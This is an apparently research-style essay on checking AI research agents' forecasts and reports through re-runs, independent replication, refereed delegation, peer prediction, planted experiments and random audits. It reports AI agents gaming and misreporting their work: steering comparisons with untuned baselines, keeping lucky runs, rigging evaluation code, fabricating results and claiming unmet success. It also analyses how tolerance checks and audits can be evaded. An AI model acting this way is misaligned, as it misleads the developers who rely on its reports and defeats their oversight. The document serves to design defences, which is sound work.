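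Whoever does the re-run can also make mistakes. Shen and colleagues compared their auditing system with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same language model for both. Codex simplified one experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the result. The auditing system ran the full evaluation and got exactly the reported figure, 99.42. Across the 96 projects, its verdicts on whether the results reproduced agreed with human auditors 91% of the time, compared with 79% for Codex. The auditing system was allowed to repair file paths and similar faults, but not to change the method. A fixed command leaves less room for mistakes in the re-run than an agent that has to work out how to run the project.

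### A report that passes the check but changes the outcome

Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.7 chance that the classifier's accuracy will be at least 0.73, then reports an accuracy of 0.74. Five re-runs of the classifier give an average accuracy of 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Meng and colleagues' formula gives a tolerance of 3 × 0.01/0.72, or 4.2%. The report is 2.8% above the average, so it passes, as would any figure from 0.69 to 0.75. If the developer accepts the report, the forecast event counts as having happened and the agent scores 0.91. If the outcome is judged by the re-runs' average instead, the event counts as not having happened and the agent scores 0.51.

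The reported score may come from a real run. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 2% of single runs reach 0.74 and 16% reach 0.73. An agent that trains four times and keeps the best run has about a 50% chance of reaching 0.73. The tolerance test can't distinguish an honestly reported lucky run from the best of several runs or an invented score.

A stricter test would reject too many honest reports: with a tolerance of one standard deviation, about a third of honest single runs would fail. Even with the three-standard-deviation tolerance, an honest figure from one run would fail about 5% of the time, because five re-runs give only a rough estimate of the average and the noise. If the auditors knew both values exactly, it would fail only 0.3% of the time. Checking against a tolerance can catch gross errors, but it can't settle which side of a nearby threshold the result falls on.

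### Averaging several runs

A single re-run is also subject to luck. If the classifier's true average is 0.72 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.01, one new run still has a 16% chance of reaching 0.73. The developer can reduce this chance by training with several new seeds and averaging the scores. For n runs, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01/√n.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of recording success if the true average is 0.72 | Chance if the true average is 0.729 |
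|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 16% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.0050 | 2% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.0033 | 0.1% | 38% |

The sealed forecast has to define the event as an average over a stated number of runs. "The average of nine runs is at least 0.73" is a different event from "one run reaches 0.73", and usually has a different probability. An agent that knew the true average was 0.72 would forecast 0.16 for the single run and expect a reward of 0.87. For the average of nine, it would forecast almost 0 and expect more than 0.99. Averaging therefore rewards knowledge of the method's real effect more reliably, but it requires nine official runs instead of one.

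New seeds also remove the benefit of searching for a lucky one. Rerunning the code with the agent's own seed is still useful for checking its report, because the figures should be almost identical. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. When they retrained programs from unchanged code, the AUC came out within about 0.0002 of the original. When they gave the whole task to the same agent again, the results typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about 50 times as much. A check that reruns fixed code can therefore use a much tighter tolerance than one that repeats the research.

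### Forecasting the whole distribution

Averaging helps little when the true value lies close to the threshold, as the last column of the table shows. Accuracies of 0.7296 and 0.7300 are practically the same result, but they count as opposite outcomes in a yes-or-no forecast. The agent can avoid this by forecasting a probability for every possible accuracy.

The continuous ranked probability score is a proper scoring rule for such forecasts. It adds up the Brier penalty, (p − y)², over all thresholds, and lower scores are better. If the agent forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 0.735 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the forecast implies a 0.69 chance that the result will be at least 0.73.

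| Recorded accuracy | Brier reward for "at least 0.73" | Distribution score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7200 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 0.7296 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.7300 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.7400 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Moving the result from 0.7296 to 0.7300 raises the Brier reward by 0.38 but barely changes the distribution score. An agent scored on its distribution would still gain from reporting 0.74 instead of 0.72, so the developer's runs have to decide the outcome under this score too. The developer can score the distribution against each run separately, which also tests whether the agent knew how noisy its experiment was.

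### How much error is unavoidable

*TasteVal* estimates how far noise limits forecasts in real machine-learning work. Its researchers ran each of 24 experiments nine times with new training seeds, using six experiments from each of four tasks. They wanted to know how well a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score could do when noise was the only remaining source of error.

They divided each forecast's error by the average change in the project's score from one experiment to the next, so a 1-point miss counted as 0.5 if the score had been changing by 2 points on average. They capped errors at 2 so that a few very bad forecasts wouldn't dominate the average. The ideal forecaster would still have an average error of 0.211. Repeating the project's last score gave an error of 0.608, and repeating its best score so far gave 0.561. At least a third of the error in these two forecasts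 was therefore noise that no forecaster could predict. The language models tested closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211.

The noise floor for *TasteVal*'s forecasts is higher than re-executing fixed code would show, because the Coder's choices add variation. Averaging nine runs would lower the floor to roughly 0.07, since it divides the noise by three, the square root of nine.

A proper scoring rule still favours honest forecasts when single runs are noisy, but each reward is a weaker measure of the forecaster's skill, so training needs more experiments. The agent also has to know how noisy its experiments are. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

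### Settling a dispute without repeating everything

Some developers don't have a trusted machine large enough for a full re-run. They could pay two outside companies to run the same training and accept the result if both agree. If they disagree, a method called refereed delegation can identify a wrong answer without repeating the whole computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to machine learning from earlier work by Canetti and colleagues.

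Suppose the training takes a million steps. Both companies start from the same model and end with different ones, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. Each company commits to its intermediate states by hashing them. The developer, acting as referee, asks both for their hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the companies diverged later, and if they don't, the companies diverged at or before that step. The referee repeats this at the midpoint of the remaining steps until only one step is left. Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The referee then takes the last state both companies agree on, computes the next step itself and sees whose answer is wrong.

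Hashing a large model after every step would be slow. Each hash of a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds in Arun and colleagues' test. In their system, Verde, the companies save only a limited number of states during training, and the referee compares the hashes of those states all at once. The companies then repeat only the disputed stretch, saving states more often. With 100 saved states per round, searching a million steps takes three rounds, and the companies repeat about 1% of the training.

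Verde then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. Computing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The whole arrangement still takes at least twice the resources of one training run, because two companies each do the run. A cryptographic proof that a single company ran the program correctly would take at least 10,000 times the resources of the run.

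The guarantee holds only if at least one company is honest. If both return the same false result, as colluding copies of one agent might, there is no dispute to settle.

### Why honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation also requires honest machines to produce exactly the same numbers, which they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the sum to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

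GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. Different GPUs may add the parts in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. The hashes then no longer match, and the referee would trace the dispute to a harmless rounding difference and blame whichever company's hardware rounded differently from the referee's.

Arun and colleagues address this with a software library, RepOps, that forces every machine to add numbers in the same order. This slows training because the GPU can do less work in parallel. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a GPU with less memory. Training the model once on each of two A100s would therefore take about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. The version they tested supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per machine, whereas developers usually train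 large models on many GPUs.

*TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences, setting an error tolerance for each type of operation. The referee looks for the first operation where the two results differ by more than rounding can explain. When the theoretical limit on rounding error is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether the difference is within the range observed in practice. The tolerance allows for different hardware, but it again leaves some room for deliberate changes, this time inside the computation.

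A developer that runs the official experiment on its own machines avoids most of these problems. Its result doesn't have to match the agent's exactly, because only the developer's result counts.

### Rigged code gives the same result again

Re-execution faithfully repeats whatever the agent wrote, including code rigged to confirm the forecast.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay study shows how well code that breaks data rules can score in a re-run. They scored each program an agent delivered on a million flights the agent had never seen. In the main experiment, 10 of 312 programs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. The best of them scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best program that followed the rules. Some had trained on labelled flights that were meant only for evaluation and came from the same year as the hidden ones. The scores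 were genuine, so a re-run could not expose the violations. The researchers found them by tracing how each program used the data and reading every suspicious case.

Meng and colleagues describe a similar loophole in a task about arranging database tables. A DeepScientist program rearranged values between columns in a way that the evaluator did not check. Its score of 0.697 passed the re-run, and only two of five AI judges flagged the code. AI-Researcher and ScientistOne found the same exploit independently. When ScientistOne could test four versions of each idea on this task, the auditors flagged almost none of its solutions for gaming the score. They flagged about half with eight versions and about 70% with 20, although each setting was run only once.

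The code may also test something other than what the agent forecast. In Shen and colleagues' audit, eight of the 33 projects that reproduced their figures had code that departed from their reports. Re-runs nearly always reproduced DeepScientist's scores, but its papers usually described a different method from the one in the code. If the agent's sealed forecast concerns a new learning-rate schedule and its script changes the training data instead, re-running the script won't test the forecast. Someone has to compare the code with the sealed description, preferably before the run.

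Running the code again also can't reveal that an agent invented a result if the invented result happens to be right. Suppose the agent reports 72.6% without ever training the classifier, and the clean run then gives 72.6%. The forecast is still scored correctly, because the outcome comes from the developer's run, and the agent gets 0.51 whether or not it did the experiment. But the match gives the developer no reason to trust the agent's reports on experiments that nobody ran again.

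## Replication by separate agents

In a replication, a second agent reads the description of an experiment, writes its own code and runs it. Unlike re-execution, which shows what the original code produces, replication tests whether the outcome follows from the experiment as described or depends on choices in that code that the description leaves out.

Replicating a result by writing new code usually costs more than running the existing code. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists budgets of about $466 for PaperBench, whose agents write new code from a paper, and about $4 for CORE-Bench, whose agents run the authors' existing code.

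### An untuned baseline

Suppose an agent registers a 0.95 probability that the new learning-rate schedule will beat the old one by at least 1 percentage point. To make this more likely, it tunes the initial step size carefully for the new schedule but leaves it at a poor default for the old one.

| Who runs the comparison | Old schedule | New schedule | Gap | Reward for the 0.95 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
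| The agent | 71.2% | 72.6% | 1.4 points | 1.00 |
| The developer, with the agent's code | 71.2% | 72.6% | 1.4 points | 1.00 |
| A replicator that tunes both schedules | 72.0% | 72.6% | 0.6 points | 0.10 |

The replicator exposes the steering only if the description requires equal treatment, such as trying five step sizes for each schedule. If the description omits tuning, the replicator may leave the old schedule untuned too. If the description specifies the poor default, a faithful replicator has to use it.

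Hidden choices can change a result even when nobody intends it. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The original paper reported a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs for these stars. Its description allowed three ways of selecting the stars, two ways of masking the sky and two ways of treating a known error in the distance measurements. The agents ran all 12 combinations and got spreads from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination matched the paper. A forecast of "at least 2 kiloparsecs" would have come true in all 12, but whether a forecast of "at least 3" came true would have depended on the choices.

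The paper mentioned the decisive correction to the distances, but the agents that read it didn't realize the correction applied to the later calculation until they saw its effect. Of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* that Wang and colleagues examined, 11 left open at least one choice that a replicator would have to make. A developer could therefore have another agent list the open choices before the forecast is sealed, and make the forecaster settle each one.

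### A blinded procedure

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides a paper's original results from the agent replicating it. One language model extracts the methods from a social-science paper, and another copies its results tables and empties every cell. The replicating agent receives the methods, the blank tables and the data, but not the paper or its code. In early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them.

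The system also checks whether the blinding worked by scanning the files and web addresses each agent opened and looking for numbers typed into the code rather than calculated. The paper and the original code stayed on the same machine as the agent, outside its permitted folder. A developer could keep them on a different machine.

For an agent's forecast, the procedure could be:

1. The agent seals its description together with the forecast. The developer's software then removes the forecast, the threshold and any hint of the expected result.
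2. The developer chooses the replicators, and the forecaster has no say.
3. Each replicator works on its own machine with only the description and the data. It can't contact the forecaster or the other replicators, or search the internet for the result.
4. If a detail is missing, the replicator asks the developer, who sends the same answer to all of them.
5. Each replicator seals its code, logs and result before it sees anyone else's.
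6. The resolver opens the results and applies a rule fixed in advance.

The second step matters because a forecaster could otherwise look for a replicator likely to confirm its forecast. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts testing the same hypothesis on the same data often disagreed about whether the data supported it. The analysts used different models and had differently worded instructions.

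A simple way to handle disagreement is to have two replicators run each experiment and accept the outcome if their results fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, a third replicator, using a different model, decides. If each replicator is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, 18% of experiments will need a third replication, and 2.8% of all experiments will end with the wrong outcome.

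If the developer finds that the description allowed two readings with opposite outcomes, the forecast can go unresolved and earn a reward of 0. This gives the forecaster a reason to write clearly. The forecaster's own result, if it has one, does not affect the score.

### How well agents replicate published work

Agents can replicate much of the published work they have been tested on, but they still make too many mistakes for a single replication to settle most disputes. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of models and agent software on 48 papers whose results human teams had already reproduced. The agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 75 to 91% of cases, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". For the best combination, over 80% of coefficients fell within the original margin of error. Between repeated runs of the same agent, 25 to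 32% of paired coefficients differed by more than that margin.

Vague or inaccurate descriptions caused the largest share of the discrepancies. One paper didn't say which number in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent assumed 100 and another correctly assumed 200. A language model identified the causes, and people who checked a sample confirmed only 67% of its labels, so the breakdown is approximate.

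*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar success rate in cancer research. An agent checked 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry and reproduced 77.4% of them. Numerical claims counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published figure. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, 60% involved missing or changed data, 11% vague methods and 11% the agent's own mistakes. The agent had access to the original papers, so a replicator that couldn't see the published results might do worse.

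### Replica and Faraday

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort to train AI agents to replicate machine learning research. The team built 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers by removing one results figure at a time and asking an agent to recreate it from the rest of the paper. The agent has one hour and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. If the full experiment is too large, it must run the most faithful smaller version it can.

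They then trained an agent called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, plans the work and delegates coding to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 tasks from fields it had not seen.

Those figures come from an AI judge that scores the quality of each attempt. They don't measure how often Faraday would reach the right yes-or-no outcome for a forecast. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (rank correlation 0.19), although the experts agreed only slightly better with each other (0.30). These comparisons used tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, so agreement on typical tasks may be higher.

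The individual attempts show how replicators go wrong. One task was to show that a type of neural network could learn to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed, GPT-5.5 working alone chose starting values and added training objectives that pushed the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed the right result. Faraday's coding assistant also tried to build the answer in by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked.

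### Replicators that cut corners

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, examined how often replicators change the experiment. Their system, ABE-Ralph, turns a paper into a list of required data, methods and comparisons, has an agent carry out the work, and then checks the numbers, the reasoning and the code. They ran it on 30 well-known machine-learning methods. It completed 93% of the runs without a technical failure, but only 13 of the 30 passed every check. The other 17 had one or more of these problems:

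| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out part of the experiment | 16 | It never ran the older image generator that DDIM was supposed to outpace |
| It changed the protocol without authorization | 6 | It trained the summarizer PEGASUS from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the published model |
| It dropped or replaced an essential part | 5 | It tested the language model BERT on different tasks from those in the paper |
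| The reduced experiment reversed the conclusion | 4 | Without large-scale pretraining, the Vision Transformer lost to older networks |
| It saved results under the wrong name | 2 | It wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

Limited computing power caused many of these problems. A sample task in the paper allows 18 hours on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory. When a program runs out of memory, an agent may shrink the images from 256 pixels across to 64, which changes the experiment. ABE-Ralph tells it to process fewer images at a time instead. The developer's description could likewise list permitted changes and require the replicator to stop and report if they aren't enough.

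The counts depend partly on ABE-Ralph's own judgement, since it sorts failures by searching for phrases such as "time budget". They also include wrong file names, which are harmless mistakes. But even without those, most of the runs would still be unreliable evidence about the original method.

### What a failed replication means

Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to replicate several results they are confident in, and say its failures don't suggest fundamental problems with the original research. A calculation supports their caution. If 80 of 100 original results are right and a replicator reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, it will fail to replicate 16 of the 80 right results and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A failed replication would then leave an even chance that the original was right.

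A successful replication is more informative here, raising the chance that the original was right from 80% to 94%. If the replicator were wrong only 5% of the time, a failed replication would lower that chance from 80% to 17%.

Replicators' mistakes probably make good methods look bad more often than they make bad methods look good, because a method usually performs worse when it is implemented incorrectly. If replicators miss 20% of real successes and never record a false one, the best forecast for an experiment with a 0.7 chance of success falls to 0.56.

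The developer can reduce such errors by including a control, a part of the experiment whose result is already known. The replicator could first train the classifier with the old schedule, which should give about 72%. If the result is only 65%, the developer can reject that replication before opening the result for the new schedule.

### When replicators make the same mistakes

Adding a second replicator helps much less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong with probability e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

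probability that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e at 10%:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 1, the two replicators always agree, so the second adds nothing. A high rate of agreement can therefore indicate a weak check.

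Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models as replicators may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the replicators share.

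Forecasts can overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models ran no experiments, but the figure suggests that replicators who guessed the outcome instead of running the experiment would often make similar guesses.

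Studies of programming come closer to replication. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. AI agents wrote the new versions, 48 of which passed an initial test. Two or more versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

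Combining the programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent errors would have given. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models mattered much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

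Replicators can also agree because they all make the same defensible choice. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) warns that if AI analysts converge on one method, their agreement hides how much the result depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested for this by changing one analytical choice at a time. Their system flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings as possibly sensitive to that choice. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and rejected nine, leaving one for further study. The method can flag doubtful findings, but people still have to check them.

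### Who checks the replicator?

A replicator also reports its own result, so it can make the same kinds of false reports as the original agent. In one example from Yu and colleagues, an agent was supposed to test PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on simulated robots. None of its nine robot runs finished, but its report still claimed success on this kind of task, based on a much simpler pole-balancing task.

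The developer can check the second agent's replication by measurement rather than by asking a third agent, whose honesty would also be in question. A fixed evaluator can score the classifier that the replicator trained, and a witness can record which code ran. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system that counts a result as replicated only if every required piece of evidence exists and passes external checks. If data, computing power or details of the method are missing, the agent can't mark the result as matched.

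The replicator should also have no stake in the outcome. A fixed reward achieves this, but gives the replicator little reason to do the work carefully, or at all. In reinforcement learning, a reward that never varies provides no training signal. The developer therefore needs some way to reward accuracy.

### Why paying for agreement backfires

Rewarding two replicators when their results match can leave them with no incentive to run the experiment. Suppose 90% of experiments succeed, and an honest replicator is wrong 10% of the time. Two honest replicators match in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An honest replicator also reports success in 82% of cases, so a partner that always reports success without running anything gets the same average reward as an honest one. If both replicators do this, they always match and get the maximum reward.

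Rewarding a replicator for matching the original result has the same weakness. It encourages the replicator to copy that result if it can find it, and to guess the expected answer if it can't. A market settled by vote would have a similar problem. If Augur paid its reporters for siding with the majority, each reporter would do best to predict the vote, regardless of what had happened.

Faraday's training reward depends partly on agreement with the original paper. The judge sees the original figure, and two of its five scores measure how closely the new figure matches it and how well the results support the paper's claim. The other three reward a faithful experiment, good use of computing power and scientific integrity. This mix is reasonable for teaching an agent to replicate established findings. But a replicator used to resolve forecasts has to report that an effect is absent as readily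 as that it is present, so the developer should drop the two scores for agreement.

A better formula subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. The developer sets each replicator's reward to the rate at which its reports match the other's on the same experiment, minus the rate at which they match on different experiments. In the example, honest replicators receive 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12 on average, and one that always reports success receives 0. This is a simple form of peer prediction, a family of rules for rewarding reports that nobody can verify directly.

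The formula still fails if replicators guess in the same way. Two copies of a model could each read the description and report success for the half of the experiments that sound most promising. Their reports would match every time on the same experiment and half the time on different ones, scoring 0.50 without either copy running anything.

### Planted experiments

The developer can instead mix in experiments whose outcomes it already knows, and reward replicators for reporting those outcomes correctly. The replicators must not be able to tell which experiments these are. The developer could create them by running some of its own experiments many times and never publishing the results.

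If every planted experiment succeeded, a replicator that always reported success would get a perfect score. Using equal numbers of successes and failures helps, but a replicator that guesses well could still score highly. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the best model predicted the direction of 82% of changes without running them. The developer should include some experiments that a forecasting model gets wrong. A replicator that only guesses would fail most of these, while one that runs them should do about as well as usual. These experiments should be a minority, because otherwise replicators could learn to report the opposite of what they expect.

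Planted experiments can also show whether two replicators make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that two programs that independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests should share about F₁F₂/T failures. Suppose two replicators each get 20 of 200 planted experiments wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 2 experiments. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56, and the developer should replace one with a different model.

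Garikaparthi and colleagues used a related method to test an inspector, an AI agent that looks through logs and file changes for signs of cheating. During development, they inserted known kinds of cheating and revised the inspector's instructions over several rounds. An inspector tuned this way may do worse on kinds of cheating that they didn't insert.

Planted experiments have a similar weakness. The developer knows their outcomes because it managed to run them reliably, so they are likely to be easier than the experiments it needs replicators for, and replicators will probably make fewer mistakes on the planted ones.

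## Random audits and penalties

Re-running or replicating every experiment can cost more than a developer is willing to spend. The developer can instead accept most of the agent's reports unchecked, audit a random sample, and penalize the agent for any report the audit shows to be false. To audit a report, the developer can compare it with the run record, re-run the experiment or replicate it in full.

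### How much auditing removes the gain

Suppose the agent believes an event has probability q, which is at least 0.5. Let c be the detection probability, the chance that the developer selects a given false report and recognizes it as false. When that happens, the agent receives −F instead of its reward.

An honest agent averages 1 − q(1 − q). The most profitable dishonest plan is to forecast certainty and claim success every time. With probability q the claim is true and pays 1. Otherwise it is a lie, which pays 1 if it goes unnoticed and −F if it doesn't, so detection costs the agent 1 + F. The plan's average reward is

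1 − (1 − q) × c × (1 + F)

This is no better than honesty when

c ≥ q/(1 + F)

Without audits, each lie gains q on average, and the rule requires the average penalty per lie, c(1 + F), to be at least as large. For an agent with a belief of 0.7, it gives these values:

| Penalty F | Detection probability needed | Reports to audit if a check recognizes 80% of false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 88% |
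| 1 | 0.35 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 18% |

At F = 4, an agent that is caught loses five times the reward it tried to gain. Some penalties for people are as large. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, cite Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover for unlicensed exports.

If an agent's honest forecast is 0.7 and F = 1, the developer needs to detect lies about misses with probability 0.35, because the agent can change its forecast as well as its report. A probability of 0.21 would be enough if the agent always forecast honestly and lied only about the result. Lying about a miss would then raise its reward from 0.51 to 0.91, and detection would lower it from 0.91 to −1, which gives a threshold of 0.40/1.91. But at that threshold, an agent that forecasts success with certainty and lies after every miss averages 0.87, compared with 0.79 for an honest one.

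If the agent thinks the event is unlikely, its best dishonest plan is to forecast 0 and invent failures, and the threshold becomes (1 − q)/(1 + F). The developer doesn't know q, so c = 1/(1 + F) is a safe choice for every experiment. This is 0.5 at F = 1 and 0.2 at F = 4.

For any given forecast, each extra lie changes the agent's average reward by the same amount, so the agent does best to lie after every miss or after none. An agent that maximizes its reward would therefore switch abruptly from honesty to lying after every miss as detection fell below the threshold.

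*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for agents that submit proposals with supporting evidence, but also includes the resources needed to prepare each kind of submission. If the formula lowers the reward for using computing time, an agent that saves time by inventing a result gains more from lying, so the developer has to detect invented results more often.

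### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the agent responds to average rewards. Models not yet trained on those rewards do so only partly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five language models which parts of a question had influenced their answers, and told them how an auditor would check the replies. When the prompt listed the average reward for each possible reply, the models overwhelmingly chose the reply with the highest one, honest or not. When they had to work out the rewards from the audit rule, they adapted much less. The threshold therefore predicts what training will reward, which may differ from what an agent does before training.

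Training also depends on the penalties that actually occur, and a rare penalty may not occur at all. If an agent tells ten lies and each has a 0.14 probability of detection, there is a 22% chance that the developer catches none of them and training reinforces all ten. With a detection probability of 0.35, the chance is about 1%. Frequent audits with a moderate penalty therefore give a more reliable training signal than rare audits with a large one, even if both make lying equally unprofitable on average.

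The calculation covers false reports but not steering. If the agent reported the best of several real runs, the log would confirm the figure.

Finally, it assumes that the developer never penalizes an honest report. In practice a check will sometimes flag one by mistake. If a is the probability that the developer selects an honest report and wrongly judges it false, the threshold becomes

c ≥ a + (1 − a) × q/(1 + F)

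Suppose a check catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. For the agent with a belief of 0.7 and F = 4, the share of reports to audit rises only from 17.5% to 18.5%. The honest agent's average reward falls from 0.79 to 0.75, because it is sometimes wrongly flagged and penalized.

If false alarms are equally likely for all honest reports, the agent still does best to state its true belief. But an auditor who is more suspicious of surprising results will wrongly penalize honest agents more often when they report unexpected successes.

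### Auditing the forecast instead of the report

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models audits of a different kind of dishonesty. The expert in this model can't lie about the outcome, but its forecast can influence the event. If the true probability is p and the expert states x, the probability may drift to

αx + (1 − α)p

where α is the strength of the influence. An auditor may discover that x differs from p, and is more likely to do so when the gap is large. Discovery costs the expert an amount K. In one version, the chance of discovery is (x − p)², so the expected cost is K(x − p)².

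No finite cost makes a strictly proper scoring rule fully honest in this model, except when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Take the earlier example of a research agent that works harder for the results it has forecast, with a true probability of 0.7 and α at 0.2. Chan's formula shows how audits reduce its best forecast under the Brier reward from the earlier 0.77:

| Cost of discovery, K | Best forecast |
|---|---|
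| 0 | 0.767 |
| 1 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.704 |

The forecast approaches 0.7 but never reaches it. For a very small exaggeration, the gain is proportional to its size, while the expected loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always produces a net gain.

Chan solves this by paying the expert a fixed amount regardless of the outcome, minus the audit cost. The expert then has no reason to influence the event, and minimizes the cost by stating the true probability. For a person, the fixed amount would be a salary.

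Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on them. During training, the developer can simply subtract the cost from the reward. The doubt is more serious after deployment, because if the agent is no longer learning from rewards, the developer has nothing to subtract the cost from.

Chan also acknowledges that the model assumes the chance of discovery depends on the true probability, which the auditor may not know. This limitation is harder to overcome, because one failed experiment doesn't show whether its chance of success was 0.7 or 0.9. An auditor checking a reported accuracy of 73.4% only has to find out whether the run produced that number, so auditing reports is much more practical than auditing single forecasts.

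### What audits find in AI-written papers

The threshold depends on how many false reports a check catches, which is difficult to measure. The largest audit of individual results is in *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who examined 144 AI-generated papers with code. Their system, FabScore, uses a coding agent to list every numerical result and figure in a paper. The agent looks for contradictions in the code and stored logs, and runs the code if these are inconclusive.

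The papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified half of them, could not check 28.8%, and labelled 21.2% as fabricated:

| What the paper misdescribed | Share of all claims | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.4% | Made-up data replaced the dataset named in the paper |
| Experiment | 16.8% | Fixed or simulated values replaced part of the experiment |
| Result | 3.0% | The reported figure contradicted the stored logs |

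Chen and colleagues count any such discrepancy as a fabrication, including a wrongly implemented formula, whether or not the AI system intended to deceive. The rate varied by source, from 0.4% of claims for FARS, a research system from 2026, to more than half for MLR-Agent, an earlier and simpler system.

The result fabrications most closely resemble false reports by a forecasting agent, and 85.9% of them contradicted stored logs or other saved files. In one case the paper gave an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2. A developer could catch such errors by comparing each report with the log, without running anything. But the agents in these papers had left the contradictory files in place. An agent under pressure to pass audits might edit or delete them, so the developer should use a run record that the agent can't alter.

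Some fabricated results would pass a re-run. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its evaluation script just added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. FabScore detected this by analyzing the code.

The audit rarely flagged honest claims as fabricated. Human experts reviewed all 144 fabrications that FabScore found in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. If that rate holds for the other papers, about 20 of its 1,479 fabrication findings were wrong, and it flagged well under 1% of honest claims.

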